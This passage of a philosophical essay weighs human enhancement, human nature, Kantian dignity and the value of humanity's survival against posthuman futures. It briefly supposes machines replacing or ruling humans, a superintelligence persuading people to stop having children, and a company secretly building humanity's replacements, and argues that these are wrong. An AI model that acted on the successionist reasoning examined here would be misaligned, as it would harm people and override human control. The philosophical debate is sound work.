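5. So enhancement endangers equal rights, and governments should confine genetic technology to therapy.

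Fukuyama supports the second step with history. Americans denied political rights to women and Black people in 1776 because they believed these groups lacked the intelligence or emotional make-up of full human beings. Rights spread as people discovered that this was false. Thomas Jefferson wrote late in life that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama warns that genetic engineers could create people who differ in this way.

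A member of Fukuyama's audience objected that people already inherit very unequal talents without losing legal equality. Fukuyama replied that today's talents do not sort people into identifiable groups and that they even out over generations, so a tycoon's son has a fair chance of amounting to little. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument to a different danger, a hereditary caste, which could form even if everyone still had Factor X. Equal access to enhancement might prevent such a caste without a ban, and Fukuyama imagines governments stepping in to raise those at the bottom.

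The second step also has problems. Hull asked why people must all be essentially the same to have rights, and said he would remain suspicious of talk about human nature until someone answered. In *Transhumanism*, his reply to Fukuyama, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that beings without a human essence can also have value in themselves, since the welfare of some animals plainly matters. Fukuyama could say that this misses the point, because a pig's welfare may matter even if the pig has no right to vote.

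A better alternative is to treat the ability to make moral choices as a threshold. Anyone who meets it has full rights, and those who far exceed it have no extra ones. Democracies already give Nobel laureates the same rights as other citizens. Even if enhanced people exceeded the threshold by more, they would have no claim to rule the rest. They might still demand a higher threshold, as aristocrats have done, which is a reason to watch how they use their power. A threshold would also give full rights to a machine capable of moral choice, whereas Fukuyama's appeal to the human genetic endowment excludes it.

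### Designed children and unchosen gifts

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries less about castes than about the relation between a designed person and the designer. Parents have always tried to shape their children, but a girl whose parents make her learn the piano can argue with them and later give it up. If they chose her genes for musical talent, she could not object beforehand and cannot undo the choice. She may wonder whether her life is fully her own. Children normally grow up to be their parents' equals, but she can never design her parents in return. Habermas concludes that people can regard one another as free and equal only if nobody has designed anybody else. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because we can presume that the child would agree.

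Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes. Habermas answers that designed genes reflect parents' intentions for their child, whereas genes inherited by chance reflect no one's intentions. This is true, but parents also act on their intentions in other ways that children cannot undo, such as giving them a first language, which few people can forget. A woman with designed musical talent can neglect it, as other people neglect talents they have by luck, and her standing as an equal seems to depend more on how others treat her than on whether her genes were designed. The argument is therefore strongest when parents aim at one particular life and weaker when they choose a trait that is useful in any life. Habermas doubts that many traits are so useful, since a person who cannot forget may wish for a worse memory.

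His argument also applies to machine successors, if they are persons. Their makers would have chosen the machines' desires as well as their abilities. A successionist who calls these machines our children therefore has to explain how they could regard their lives as their own.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks the main trouble with enhancement is the wish for mastery. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that talents and children come to us partly as gifts, and that we live better when we remember this. Parents who accept a child as a gift love her whatever traits she has. Citizens who know their talents are partly luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky. If parents could choose talents, the successful might think they owed others nothing, and neighbours might blame a disabled child's parents for failing to prevent the disability.

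A gift normally has a giver, and religious believers can name one. Sandel thinks that secular people can share the attitude, as they do when they call a singer gifted. It is harder to explain why we should accept what we have not chosen, since diseases such as smallpox are also unchosen. Sandel replies that medicine helps natural capacities to flourish, whereas enhancement overrides them.

That reply requires a line between treatment and enhancement, and so does Fukuyama's policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* calls the distinction logically clear but says its use and moral significance are disputed. Fukuyama himself gives a hard case, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which he describes as the far end of a normal range in how well children can sit still. He accepts drugs for children at the extreme, but complains that doctors also prescribe them for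 many in a grey zone. Vaccines are another hard case, because they give people defences they could otherwise get only by catching the disease, yet few people object to them as a grab for mastery. Parents can also have the bad attitude Sandel describes when they hire a tutor, and can choose a gene without it.

### Typical traits and bad traits

Much of human nature does not deserve protection. Machery's own examples of traits that might belong to it include bias against outsiders. Gregory Kaebnick (2024), in *Nature, Human Nature, and Biotechnology*, notes that large parts of the population consider homosexuality unnatural. If they mean that it is uncommon, that is no reason to object to it, since red hair is uncommon too. If they mean that it is bad for people, they have to show the harm, and calling it unnatural does not do that. Foot and Thompson avoid the mistake of treating the typical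 as good, because they do not base their judgements on averages. But anyone who describes the human form of life can write their own prejudices into the description.

In *Human nature and enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that altering or even destroying human nature is not wrong in itself. Human nature contains both good and bad characteristics, and he sees no reason to think that removing some of the bad ones would endanger the good ones so much that we must leave them all alone. He also argues that we would not lose our ability to tell good from bad, since we already use a conception of the good when we judge human nature. He concludes that the debate about enhancement would be clearer without appeals to human nature.

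Fukuyama argues that our good traits depend on our bad ones, which may answer the first of these points. Without aggression, he says, we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. We cannot foresee what else will change if we remove one trait. This is a good reason for caution, especially with changes that children inherit. But each connection needs its own evidence, and many people seem to love deeply without much jealousy. If we could remove the bad trait and keep the good one, this argument would give us no reason to object.

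Daniel Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for ‘human nature’ in debates about human enhancement?* (2015), reject what they call the Inert View. This is the more general claim that nothing about what is good or right follows from the mere fact that a trait belongs to our nature. An example shows why someone might reject it. Company is good for humans and long isolation harms them, while many octopuses live alone without harm. The natures of the two animals explain the difference, so facts about human nature help to determine what is good for us. But Buchanan can accept this. Cruelty may also be part of our nature, and that is no reason to keep it if we could safely get rid of it.

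### A life without grief

Suppose a safe genetic change removes grief. People who have it still love their families and remember the dead, but feel no sorrow when someone dies. Their children inherit the change.

Someone who uses the descriptive concept will first ask whether grief is widespread and has an evolutionary history. Both are probably true, and grief may have evolved from the distress that young animals feel when they lose their mothers. So people with the change lack a typical human trait, but Machery would see nothing wrong in that. If the change spread to nearly everyone, grief would no longer be typical. A biologist might warn that grief is hard to separate from attachment, as Fukuyama says of jealousy and love, but the example assumes that the change has no side effects.

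Someone who uses the normative concept will ask what part grief plays in a human life. Humans love particular people and mourn them when they die. A father who feels nothing at his daughter's death seems to lack something, even if he is cheerful and works well. Loving her partly meant regarding her as irreplaceable, and it is hard to see how he could do that and not mind losing her. Grief also prompts neighbours to bring food to the house. Nussbaum includes the ability to grieve for absent loved ones under emotions in her list. On her view, the change takes something away from people even if they feel better.

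This does not make all relief from grief wrong. Some mourners cannot work or look after their remaining children for years, and treatment gives them back those capabilities. Nussbaum's list protects the ability to grieve but does not require anyone to suffer. A widower who takes a sedative to get through the funeral keeps that ability, while parents who remove it from all their descendants deprive them of a capability on the list.

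Buchanan's readers might press the case further by imagining a widow who wishes her husband were alive, keeps his letters and visits his grave, but feels no pain. If her love is intact, she is not obviously worse off without the pain. Some bereaved people recover quickly, and their friends do not conclude that they never loved. A defender of grief could reply that a wish without pain is more like wanting better weather than like love. The two sides disagree about what love involves, and neither can settle the matter by pointing out that grief is natural.

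### Beings of another kind

A conscious machine that had never been able to grieve would lack what the father lacked, but he fell short of a standard for humans, which wouldn't apply to the machine, just as a cactus isn't defective for having shallower roots than an oak. A judge who uses an Aristotelian standard can count what humans lose in a posthuman future. In forced replacement, they lose everything on Nussbaum's list, starting with life. But the judge may have no standard for deciding whether the machines that replace them live well.

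Applying Aristotle's argument directly to machines makes the problem worse. If a thing is good of its kind when it performs its function well, the paperclip maximiser in Alexander's story is an excellent machine of its kind. Anyone who thinks its success is a disaster needs a reason that does not come from the kind of machine it is.

The same limit applies to successionists. Charles Rubin argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) that enthusiasts make the robot future attractive by describing goods that humans want, such as immortality and perfect health. Robots might not care about these goods, so whether their world would be better is an open question. Rubin compared us to a distant lemur-like ancestor, which would react to our world with fear and confusion. The comparison supports his claim that we cannot judge so strange a future. It also weakens any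 argument against that future based on our horror at it, since the ancestor's fear would not show that human life is bad.

One way round the limit is to judge by a wider kind than the human species. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that the central difference between humans and other animals is that humans can step back from their desires and ask whether those desires give them reasons to act. On the most radical version of this view, the kind that matters is persons, meaning all who act for reasons, and it could include aliens, angels and artificial agents. The British philosopher Roger Scruton added that persons hold one another responsible and feel guilt and gratitude. This standard could count against a paperclip maximiser. But it no longer depends on human biology, and it gives no reason to prefer a human to a machine that reasons well and keeps its promises. The Renaissance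 philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who thought that humans have no fixed nature, would have regretted this change less.

Gradual enhancement causes a different problem, because the standard might change along with the people. In her reply to the biologists, Hursthouse allows that if human nature changed enough, what it means for humans to flourish would change too. Each generation could then meet its own standard. People alive today can still ask what their children would lose by the next step, but they are poorly placed to say that the people at the end of the process live badly.

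### Vulnerability and the body

Some authors try to make up for the missing standard by arguing that a good mind of any kind needs something like our body. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, William Stewart (2024) argues that humans know murder is wrong because they can feel pain and loss, and that they can feel because they have a central nervous system. He holds that such a system has to grow and that nobody can manufacture or simulate it. He concludes that AI would always lack a reliable ethics and that humans should remain "the leaders of the universe".

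Nervous systems support feeling in animals, but this does not show that nothing else could. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought digital minds with feelings were possible in principle. And if a nervous system has to grow, someone might grow one for a machine. Stewart also compares AI to a human psychopath, who can imitate empathy without having it. But psychopaths have central nervous systems, so having one does not guarantee good ethics. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that hurting others is wrong. Even if humans did have better ethics, that would not entitle them to lead the universe, just as superior gifts would not entitle Faggella's successor to lead it.

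Rubin makes a more modest claim, that love, courage and charity are inseparable from human finitude. This is plausible for courage, since a brave person must have something to lose. A machine with backup copies could not risk its life as a firefighter does, though it might risk its friends or its life's work. Charity requires someone in need. But we do not start fires to let firefighters be brave, and we would not keep cancer for the sake of good nurses. Vulnerability can explain why we admire these virtues without giving us a reason to stay as vulnerable as we are.

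MacIntyre uses vulnerability more carefully, describing humans as dependent rational animals. We begin helpless and learn to reason only because others look after us and teach us, and many of us need care again through illness or old age. A good human life therefore needs a community in which people give and receive care without calculating exactly what they owe each other. This is a reason to worry about a guardianship in which machines do all the caring, because people would still receive care but no one would need theirs.

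## Judging by inherent dignity

Someone who judges the forced replacement of people by machines on the basis of inherent dignity refuses to weigh what people would lose against what the machines would gain. They hold that each person has a worth that gains elsewhere cannot make up for, so it makes no difference how well the machines would live afterwards. A judge who starts from human nature instead can list the losses but has trouble weighing them against the gains.

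The word "dignity" comes from the Latin *dignitas*, which meant rank or standing that some people had and others lacked. Modern speakers use "dignity" both for something everyone has, which makes it wrong to torture a prisoner, and for something only some people achieve, such as a prisoner who bears a sentence well.

### Greatness and worth

In *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, a speech he wrote in 1486, Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined that God had given every fixed nature to other creatures by the time he made Adam, so God left Adam without one. God told Adam to shape himself as he liked, and that he could sink to the level of the animals or rise to the divine. Pico thought this freedom made humans the most wonderful thing in creation.

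Later readers, many of them followers of Kant, took the speech as a declaration of human dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola* (2008) calls this a mistake. Pico never gave the speech, because the pope stopped the debate it was meant to introduce, and others added its title after Pico's death. He wanted people to leave their bodies behind, live like angels and finally lose their separate selves in union with God. That was a posthuman ambition, though he hoped to achieve it through philosophy, magic and Jewish mysticism.

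In Pico's account, human greatness is also easy to lose. He wrote that a man who crawls after his appetites is a plant, not a man. If people's worth depends on how they use their freedom, that worth cannot protect those who use their freedom badly.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguished dignity from price. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, while a thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they meet people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have what Kant called an affective price, because people enjoy them. Kant held that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

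Successionists usually praise their machines for intelligence and inventiveness. Kant put such talents among the things that have a price, meaning that an equivalent can replace them. A firm can give an accountant's job to someone faster, but the newcomer replaces her only at work, and his speed doesn't give anyone permission to get rid of her.

### The ground that Article 1 leaves open

The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) begins by recognizing the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. Its first article states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights and that they have reason and conscience, but it does not explain how the two statements are connected.

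The delegates had reasons for this omission. According to Columbia University's *Article 1*, a draft named nature as the source of people's reason and conscience. Belgium proposed deleting "nature", and the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, agreed because he wanted to avoid theological debates. Chang then suggested dropping reason and conscience as well. Charles Malik of Lebanon objected that the article should state what distinguishes humans from animals. The delegates kept reason and conscience in the text but did not state where people get them.

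Believers and atheists could both accept this wording. People can agree that torture is wrong without agreeing why, and governments don't need to agree on the reasons to adopt a declaration. In Article 1, reason might be the basis of dignity or only something that most humans have. The word "born" counts against the first reading, because newborns can't reason yet.

This silence is a problem for judging posthuman futures. The children of enhanced parents would presumably count as members of the human family for many generations. A machine with reason and conscience would fit the article's second sentence but not its first, so we would have to settle the question the delegates avoided to decide whether it had dignity.

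### What respect for dignity rules out

People who disagree about the source of dignity can still agree on much of what it requires. Most clearly, it forbids killing people to increase total welfare. If a person has no equivalent, even a happier being cannot replace them. In the invented example used earlier, the flourishing machines have twice the total welfare of the same number of humans, but the extra welfare goes to the machines and does not compensate anyone who died to make room for them.

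Respect for dignity also rules out using people merely as means. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. The lender cannot share the man's purpose, because the plan works only if the lender does not know it. We use plumbers and teachers as means too, but not merely as means, because they know what they are agreeing to and have purposes of their own. An AI company that promised the public obedient tools while secretly building humanity's replacements would wrong the public as the borrower wrongs the lender, even before anyone died.

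In forced replacement, the machines might clear us away as builders clear trees, without using us for anything. But Kant also requires us always to treat people as ends, and clearing them away fails to do that.

Deciding people's fate without them is wrong for a related reason. Kant thought that a rational being was subject only to laws that it could regard as its own. He called an ideal community of such beings a realm of ends, in which each member both makes the laws and obeys them. If a few engineers chose extinction for everyone, they would act as lawmakers and treat everyone else as things to be used. The principle behind a decision has to be one that those living under it could share as reasoning beings, though they need not all approve the decision itself. Kant noted that a convicted criminal would argue against his judge, and did not think this made the sentence unjust. A sincere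 successionist might say that he could share the principle that better beings may remove worse ones, but that would at most entitle him to volunteer for his own removal.

These prohibitions block the welfare argument at its fourth premise, that we should bring about the better outcome. Kant called humanity the "supreme limiting condition" on everyone's freedom of action. Someone who agrees can accept that machines have welfare, that they would produce more of it than humans, and even that a world full of machines would be better, without accepting that anyone may kill people to bring that world about. Similarly, ten heirs may not poison a rich man, even if his death would increase their happiness by much more than it reduced his.

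Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that humanity's importance is a matter of status, not value, so "the value of humanity" is a misleading phrase. A person's status determines how we should treat them, but it doesn't require us to produce as many people with that status as we can. This offers a way to resist a version of the welfare argument that replaces welfare with dignity. A successionist could treat dignity as a quantity and argue that, if each person has enormous value, a thousand billion machine persons would have more of it than 10 billion humans.

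Extreme cases make the prohibition harder to defend. Many people who believe in dignity would reluctantly allow the killing of one innocent person to save a billion. A successionist might argue that if numbers can matter that much, a trillion happy machines could justify replacing humanity. But the billion people would otherwise die, and each of them has a claim to be rescued. Machines that nobody has built have no such claim, and lose nothing if they never exist. An exception for rescue therefore does not support replacement. The case would be harder if the machines already existed and could survive only at our expense, although even then we should first look for a way to share.

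### Rational agents of other kinds

According to a note in Allen Wood's translation, Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends, choose means to them and organise them into a whole. The term is therefore not limited to our species. Kant says that every other rational being regards its own existence as an end for the same reason that humans do. A machine that could act on moral principles would therefore have dignity, whatever it was made of. It would be wrong to own it, deceive it for profit or delete it when a newer version came out.

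High intelligence would not be enough for dignity. The paperclip maximiser is very good at finding means to its goal, but it cannot ask whether the goal is worth pursuing or whether others could accept the principle it acts on. If it is incapable of morality, then on Kant's account it has no dignity, only a low price.

A machine that reasons morally but feels nothing is a less clear case. Kant bases dignity on reason and denies that moral duty rests on feelings or impulses. Taken literally, his view implies that unconscious machines might have dignity, so a world where they had replaced humans might still be full of persons. Many people will think such a world would contain no one to respect. They might argue that a machine cannot really set ends for itself unless something matters to it. A Kantian who accepts this has to add consciousness to the conditions for dignity.

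Extending dignity to machines does not reduce anyone else's. It would forbid humans from exterminating peaceful machines, just as human dignity forbids machines from exterminating humans. Either side could still defend itself against attack.

### Humans who lack rational agency

Kant's account admits machines easily but has trouble with some humans:

1. A being has inherent dignity only if it is capable of rational agency.
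2. Some humans, including those with the most severe brain injuries, lack this capacity and will never have it.
3. So some humans lack inherent dignity.

Almost every humanist rejects the conclusion, and Article 1 contradicts it. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, examines the cases of Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three infants in the United Kingdom with devastating brain damage. Doctors testified that the infants could not see, hear or respond meaningfully, and were unlikely to feel pain or be conscious. The courts authorised doctors to withdraw life support and held that continuing it would be an affront to the infants' dignity. But on a strictly Kantian account the infants had no dignity, because they could not reason.

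The philosopher Suzy Killmister accepts something like the conclusion. As Ryan reports, she defines dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles, so these infants don't have it, though she holds that they still deserve moral consideration. This definition keeps the concept clear, but a humanist who wants dignity to protect everyone would need another concept for the people who most need protection.

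Appealing to the potential to reason would not include these infants because, unlike ordinary babies, they would not have learned to. Basing their dignity on their families' love would give an abandoned child less dignity than a cherished one, so dignity would no longer be inherent.

The most common reply appeals to what kind of being someone is. *Human dignity and ontological foundations*, a 2026 paper for the health professions in the tradition of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, treats dignity as a property rooted in human nature. It rejects the view, which it attributes to the philosopher Peter Singer, that only beings with certain abilities count as persons. On this approach, a human being has a rational nature even when injury prevents them from reasoning. We do seem to think this way about misfortune, since we consider it a terrible loss when a child can never learn to speak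 but not when a kitten can't.

The example shows that we judge whether the child is badly off by a human standard, but not that her moral status comes from that standard. Suppose a rare mutation enabled one chimpanzee to talk, make promises and argue about justice. If dignity depended only on kind, this chimpanzee would lack it, because chimpanzees in general cannot do these things. Yet she could ask us not to kill her and explain why we shouldn't. A defender can answer that either belonging to the right kind or having the right abilities is enough for dignity. This answer protects both the chimpanzee and the child, but it doesn't explain why kind matters when the abilities are missing.

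A follower of Aquinas might compare the injured child to a sleeping Frenchwoman, who can still speak French although she isn't doing so. But the sleeper has an ability she will use when she wakes, while the child's brain may have nothing left that could support reasoning. To say that the child still has a rational nature, we need a theory of what natures are. Some religious believers have such a theory, and others say that she bears the image of God. Secular humanists who appeal to the kind of being she is have more to explain, especially since biologists doubt that species have essences. They also have to show that they are not simply favouring their own species.

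The appeal to kind becomes stranger when applied to machines. It is hard to say what kind of thing a computer is when it might run a spam filter one day and a moral reasoner the next. If we classified machines by their software, a damaged copy of a rational program would belong to a rational kind even if it could no longer form a sentence, and we would owe it what we owe a human with a severe brain injury. Someone might restrict the relevant kinds to living things, but they would have to give a reason.

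Ryan instead borrows the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Showing someone recognition respect means giving the morally important facts about them their proper weight when deciding what to do. For a sick infant, these facts include vulnerability to harm, possible benefit from treatment and the bonds with parents. Withdrawing treatment can therefore respect the infant's dignity. Ryan starts from the wide agreement in medicine that patients count morally, and does not try to prove which beings do.

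This works well in a hospital, where people already agree about who the patients are, but people disagree about the status of machines. Ryan also distinguishes her view from those that treat dignity as an inviolable limit on action, and that limit is what blocked the welfare argument. If respecting people means weighing the facts about them properly, a successionist can claim to have done so.

A humanist can avoid some of these difficulties by treating rational agency as sufficient for dignity but not necessary. Anyone who can reason morally then has dignity, and others may have it for a reason we have not yet identified. This theory is unsatisfying, but it is enough to condemn forced replacement, which kills billions of people who are clearly rational agents. It gives less protection under guardianship, because the machine rulers might conclude that only those who can reason morally have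 dignity. Humans who cannot would then depend on the rulers' kindness.

### Whether dignity is a useless concept

Disagreement about who has dignity, and why, is one reason to consider dropping the word. In *Dignity is a useless concept*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003) argued that dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. In her view, appeals to dignity are either slogans or vague versions of more precise ideas. According to an essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she thinks people who ask for dignity at the end of life are asking to make their own decisions about treatment. In other cases, she thinks the word stands in for confidentiality or a ban on discrimination.

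Her editorial provoked many replies. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, finds that some critics attacked claims she had not made, while others showed that the concept covers cases that respect for autonomy does not. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives two such cases, voluntary slavery and dire poverty. If dignity were only autonomy, neither would in itself violate it, a conclusion few people other than some libertarians would accept. The paper adds that we could eliminate talk of rights in the same way, as Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx wished to. Macklin could reply that autonomy plus a list of basic rights covers both cases, and the paper grants that this would satisfy liberals and probably most lawyers.

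*Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* (2024) cites Macklin's charge and objects that religious writers often use dignity to defend theological positions without giving theological arguments.

We can test Macklin's claim against posthuman futures. We can condemn forced replacement as a failure to respect persons, and lose nothing by leaving out the word "dignity". But respect for persons has to include Kant's idea that a person has no equivalent, or the welfare argument succeeds. Anyone who accepts that idea still relies on the concept of dignity, but calls it respect for persons, as Macklin prefers. Autonomy alone is a worse substitute for dignity. If everyone freely signed a contract giving machines permanent power over all their decisions, each signature would be an autonomous act, as a voluntary slave's would be, but we could still object to the result.

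Macklin's challenge is therefore useful against careless appeals to dignity. If someone says that a brain implant violates human dignity, we can ask which person it wrongs and how. They might answer that the implant involves coercion or deceit, or that it lets a company read its customers' thoughts. If they have no such answer, they may only dislike implants.

### Bostrom's case for posthuman dignity

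Bostrom (2005) wrote *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* in reply to writers who feared that enhancement would destroy dignity. One of them, Leon Kass, predicted that technical mastery over human nature would make people like contented cows, and cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom pointed out that the rulers in the novel deliberately stunt most characters' minds, which is the opposite of the enhancement transhumanists propose.

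He begins his main argument by separating two meanings of dignity. The first is moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The second is excellence or nobility, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both.

Bostrom takes up Fukuyama's fear that some people will lose their dignity if we stop treating it as uniquely human. He says this assumes there is a fixed amount of moral status, so that some must lose it when others gain it. History suggests otherwise, since Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and nobody else had to lose it. He thinks we could extend it again to posthumans, "flesh or silicon".

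This is a good answer to the fear that dignity is scarce, but the historical examples do not show who should have it. Women already had the same dignity as men when the law denied it, so the reformers were correcting a mistake. Whether denying dignity to a particular machine would also be a mistake depends on what gives a being dignity. Bostrom also suggests deciding the status of fetuses, patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease and the brain-dead separately from that of new beings, but the questions are hard to separate. If we grant machines dignity because they can reason, we raise the question of whether humans who cannot reason have it too.

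Bostrom's case is easier to make for excellence. People differ greatly in courage and kindness, and he sees no reason why posthumans could not surpass us in both. Some might become worse, as some people do now, but he thinks education and persuasion are better remedies than a ban.

Bostrom's closing section starts to blur the two meanings of dignity. He writes that dignity "in its modern sense" depends on our present qualities and potential, not on our ancestry. Potential is relevant to excellence, but an inalienable right to respect should not depend on how much anyone can improve. He then observes that a hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman, although cities, cars and supermarkets have neither taken away our moral status nor made us base. He concludes from this that becoming posthuman need not mean losing our dignity, but he does not say which meaning he intends.

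Bostrom's shift between meanings of "dignity" does not ruin his argument, because he has already argued for each meaning separately. The shift would matter if a successionist used it to conclude that nobler beings have a higher moral status and may therefore replace us. Bostrom does not conclude this. He holds that whoever creates a being powerful enough to take over the planet must ensure that it has humane inclinations, which would hardly be necessary if its excellence entitled it to rule.

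Bostrom's later *Dignity and Enhancement* separates the meanings of dignity more clearly. It focuses on dignity as a quality, which comes in degrees and can belong to things that are not persons, and suggests that this quality might become more important in a posthuman world. It treats human dignity, the supposed ground of everyone's full moral status, as a different concept. In his *Commentary on Bostrom* in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin objects that Bostrom leaves aside the question of dignity's ultimate ground. The objection is fair, but the delegates who drafted Article 1 left that question aside too.

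### Existing people and people not yet born

In a voluntary handover, nobody kills, deceives or coerces anyone. Kant condemned suicide because he thought it used one's own person as a means, but people who choose to be the last generation do not kill themselves. If a few couples refused to join in, respect for dignity would require protecting them and any children they had, but it would not require the others to have children.

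This follows from how dignity blocks the welfare argument. For Kant, a person is an end in the sense that they already exist and we must not act against them. He also asks us to help others achieve their ends, but this applies only to people who have ends. So if dignity does not require us to create more machines, it does not require us to create more humans either.

Kant remarks that without beings who are ends in themselves, nothing of absolute worth would exist anywhere. He uses this to argue for a supreme moral principle, not for a duty to continue the human species, though a Kantian might look for such a duty there. Even if the remark did give us a reason to ensure that persons continue to exist, machines capable of morality would be persons. It could therefore count against leaving the world to machines incapable of morality, such as paperclip maximisers, but it would give no reason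 to prefer human successors to moral machines.

Some people will still think something has gone badly wrong when the last human dies, even if she dies old, content and in good company. If they are right, the end of humanity is itself wrong, since nobody has wronged her.

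## Whether humanity ought to continue

The philosopher Émile Torres classifies opinions about the end of humanity by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early. People disagree about whether it also matters that there are no humans afterwards.

In 2025 Torres applied this distinction to extinction by superintelligence. Suppose a machine kills everyone with drones and engineered diseases. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the suffering and the early deaths make this bad. Now suppose the machine instead gives everyone good arguments against having children, people freely accept them, and the species dies out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view finds nothing bad in this, but someone with a further-loss view does, because the world has lost something besides the people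 who died. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable.

Pro-extinctionists think that a world without humans would be better than one with them, though most condemn killing to bring it about. David Benatar, the best known, argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. On this view, an empty world has an advantage over ours and no disadvantage. Benatar supports this asymmetry with the common belief that it is wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. A simpler explanation of this belief is that the suffering child would exist and could complain, while the happy child, if not created, would never exist to miss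 anything. This explanation does not imply that an empty world is better.

Respect for dignity does not require anyone to create more people, so a humanist who thinks the second ending is bad needs another reason.

### Reasons for humanity to continue

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. One explanation of why this matters is that future people would add to total welfare, but that reasoning also supports replacing humans with happier machines. Other philosophers have tried to explain why this matters without adding up welfare.

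Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, proposed a new moral law in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). People should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Earlier moralists had not needed such a law, he thought, because nobody had had the power to end humanity. He admitted that a person could will the end of humanity without contradicting himself, so he could not derive the law from consistency alone. Instead he argued roughly as follows:

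1. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for others.
2. It is good that there is responsibility in the world, and those who are capable of it ought to preserve it.
3. So our first responsibility is to make sure that there are humans in the future.

Hans Jonas argued that we have a duty to preserve "genuine human life". This duty is not owed to future individuals, who have no right to be born. Keeping humans well fed would not fulfil it if they had lost the capacity for responsibility, so guardianship might fail his test even if the population grew.

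The second premise is hard to defend. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers, but if they all went home for good, she would not have to lure some back into the water. Jonas could reply that she would still be responsible for other things, whereas after our extinction nobody would be responsible for anything. This difference is real, but it persuades only those who already think a world with responsibility in it is better. The first premise might also stop being true. Jonas thought that machines had no purposes of their own because, unlike organisms, they do not have to keep themselves alive. If he was wrong and some machine could be responsible for others, his argument would not show that the responsible beings had to be human.

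Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind our capacities for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. He thinks the right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which does not require making more of it. He can therefore want humanity to last without wanting the population to be as large as possible. He adds that we have reason to want humanity to flourish, not just survive.

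Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that we can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes because the one we have will last, but humans die. If respecting their value never requires us to create more of them, it permits extinction, which Frick does not intend. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. Frick could use this comparison in reply, since we can keep a forest alive without wanting trees everywhere. Finneron-Burns objects that nobody can say how many trees make a forest or how many people make up humanity. This is true, but we don't need an exact number to recognise that a forest, or humanity, is gone.

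A more serious problem for Frick is that machines might have every capacity on his list. His argument would then give us a reason to ensure that some such beings exist, but none to preserve humans in particular.

Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. In his doomsday scenario, you will live to a normal old age, but you know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In another, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expects that many people would lose heart. A researcher might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that would take fifty years to find, and even reading and music might seem less worthwhile. He concludes, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that in one specific sense the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. We manage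 to care about things even though we know we will die, but the imminent end of the human race would threaten that ability much more.

This is partly a prediction, and it may be exaggerated. People in hospices still enjoy music and care about their friends. Even if the prediction is right, an equivalence theorist can accept it, because the despair of the last generations is part of the process of going extinct. Scheffler's best answer is that the despair is a response to a loss. If a drug kept the last generation cheerful, most of us would not think it had solved the problem. He also argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, so people who value friendship and singing have a reason to want a future with friends and singers in it.

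The review of Kirsch's book in The New Atlantis argues that if humanity decided to die out, people would still have to keep things running until the end, and might find the work absurd. In a voluntary handover, machines could do that work and take over some of the projects. A mathematician might be glad to leave an unfinished proof to a conscious machine that would enjoy completing it. The cancer researcher would be in a different position, since machines do not get cancer. Scheffler's argument is therefore stronger against an empty world than against one with successors.

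Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he is reasonably confident that these will eventually favour hastening its end. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between loyalty to their own projects and an impartial duty to die out.

### Keeping what already exists

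G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended one kind of conservatism. He thought we have a reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Suppose an old chapel is worth 100 and a builder offers to put a chapel worth 110 on the same site. Someone who wants as much value as possible will accept, but Cohen would keep the old chapel. He argued that if we were always ready to make such exchanges, we would value only the amount of value in the chapel, not the chapel itself.

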